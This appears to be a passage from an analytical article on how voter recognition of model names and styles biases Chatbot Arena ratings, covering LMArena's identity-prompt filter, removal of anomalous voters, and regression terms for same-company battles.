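Suppose model A wins 60% of the battles with the correct names and 50% with the names swapped. The swap moves the better-liked name from A to B, so the gap between the two results counts the difference between the names twice. Half the gap in log-odds is 0.20, so A's name gives it an advantage of about 35 rating points over B. If voters in ordinary blind battles recognise 30% of both models' answers, that advantage falls to about 11 points. This is probably an overestimate, because voters who guess a model's identity are less sure of it than voters who see its name.

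The arena could run the guessing test again with rewritten answers. If the recognition rate fell from 30% to 5%, the same calculation would give an advantage of about 2 points. Rewriting would then have removed most of the problem for human voters, even if a classifier could still tell which model wrote each answer.

### What Chatbot Arena filters out

Chatbot Arena's own measures deal mainly with users who ask which model they are using. In July 2025 LMArena strengthened its filter for such prompts. A language model now looks for attempts to extract a model's identity, such as "What is your name?", and LMArena discards those conversations and any associated ones. The filter flagged less than 4% of all votes. In January 2026 LMArena began applying this and other filters more consistently to all its votes, and the rankings hardly changed.

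This catches cases that the original keyword filter could miss, such as answers that contain clues about the model's maker but not the maker's name. But like that filter, it keeps the votes of people who recognise a model from its phrasing. An attempt to find out the model's identity accompanied 4% of votes. The share of votes in which people recognised a model without asking could be much higher or close to zero.

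People who can recognise a model's answers can also vote deliberately for or against it. Since September 2025, LMArena has removed the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

### The two terms added in May 2026

The closest Chatbot Arena has come to correcting for a link with a model's maker is adding terms for battles inserted into ordinary chats. LMArena inserts these battles into 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to a model of their choice, and applies the terms to its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings.

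In a simple version of this regression, the log-odds that the left-hand model wins are

β_A − β_B + Z·γ + α·D + δ·S

D, which LMArena calls "is_direct_battle", is 1 for an inserted battle and 0 for any other, so α measures the left-hand answer's advantage in inserted battles. S, or "same_org_indicator", is 1 if only the left-hand model comes from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only the right-hand model does, and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient, δ, measures the advantage of coming from that company. LMArena has not published the sizes of α and δ.

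Unlike the general advantage *h*, δ can be estimated from the votes because S changes from battle to battle for the same model. A Claude model has the advantage when it continues a chat that another Claude model began, but not one that Gemini began. Its column in the regression is the same in both cases, so δ has to account for the difference in its win rate. In ordinary battles, which have no earlier conversation, S is always 0, so the model's coefficient includes any benefit from being recognised.

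LMArena's changelog does not establish why the advantage exists. Users may find it easier to recognize another model from the same company because they chose the earlier model by name and have just read its answers. An answer that keeps the same tone and layout may also seem to fit the conversation better, even to someone who never thinks about which model wrote it. Or users may have chosen that company's model because they already liked the way it writes.

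LMArena doesn't need to know which explanation is right to rank the models, because the advantage depends on which model the user was talking to before and so should not count towards a model's score. The cause matters more for ordinary battles. If the cause is continuity, the problem is largely confined to chats already under way. But if it is recognition, regular users can probably recognise some models in ordinary battles too, and the regression has no term for that there.

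The site could test this by assigning models at random in some direct chats and hiding their names in half of those. Users would still see a consistent style from one turn to the next, but not the model's name. If the same-company advantage were just as large when names were hidden, it would be unlikely to come from users recognizing the company.
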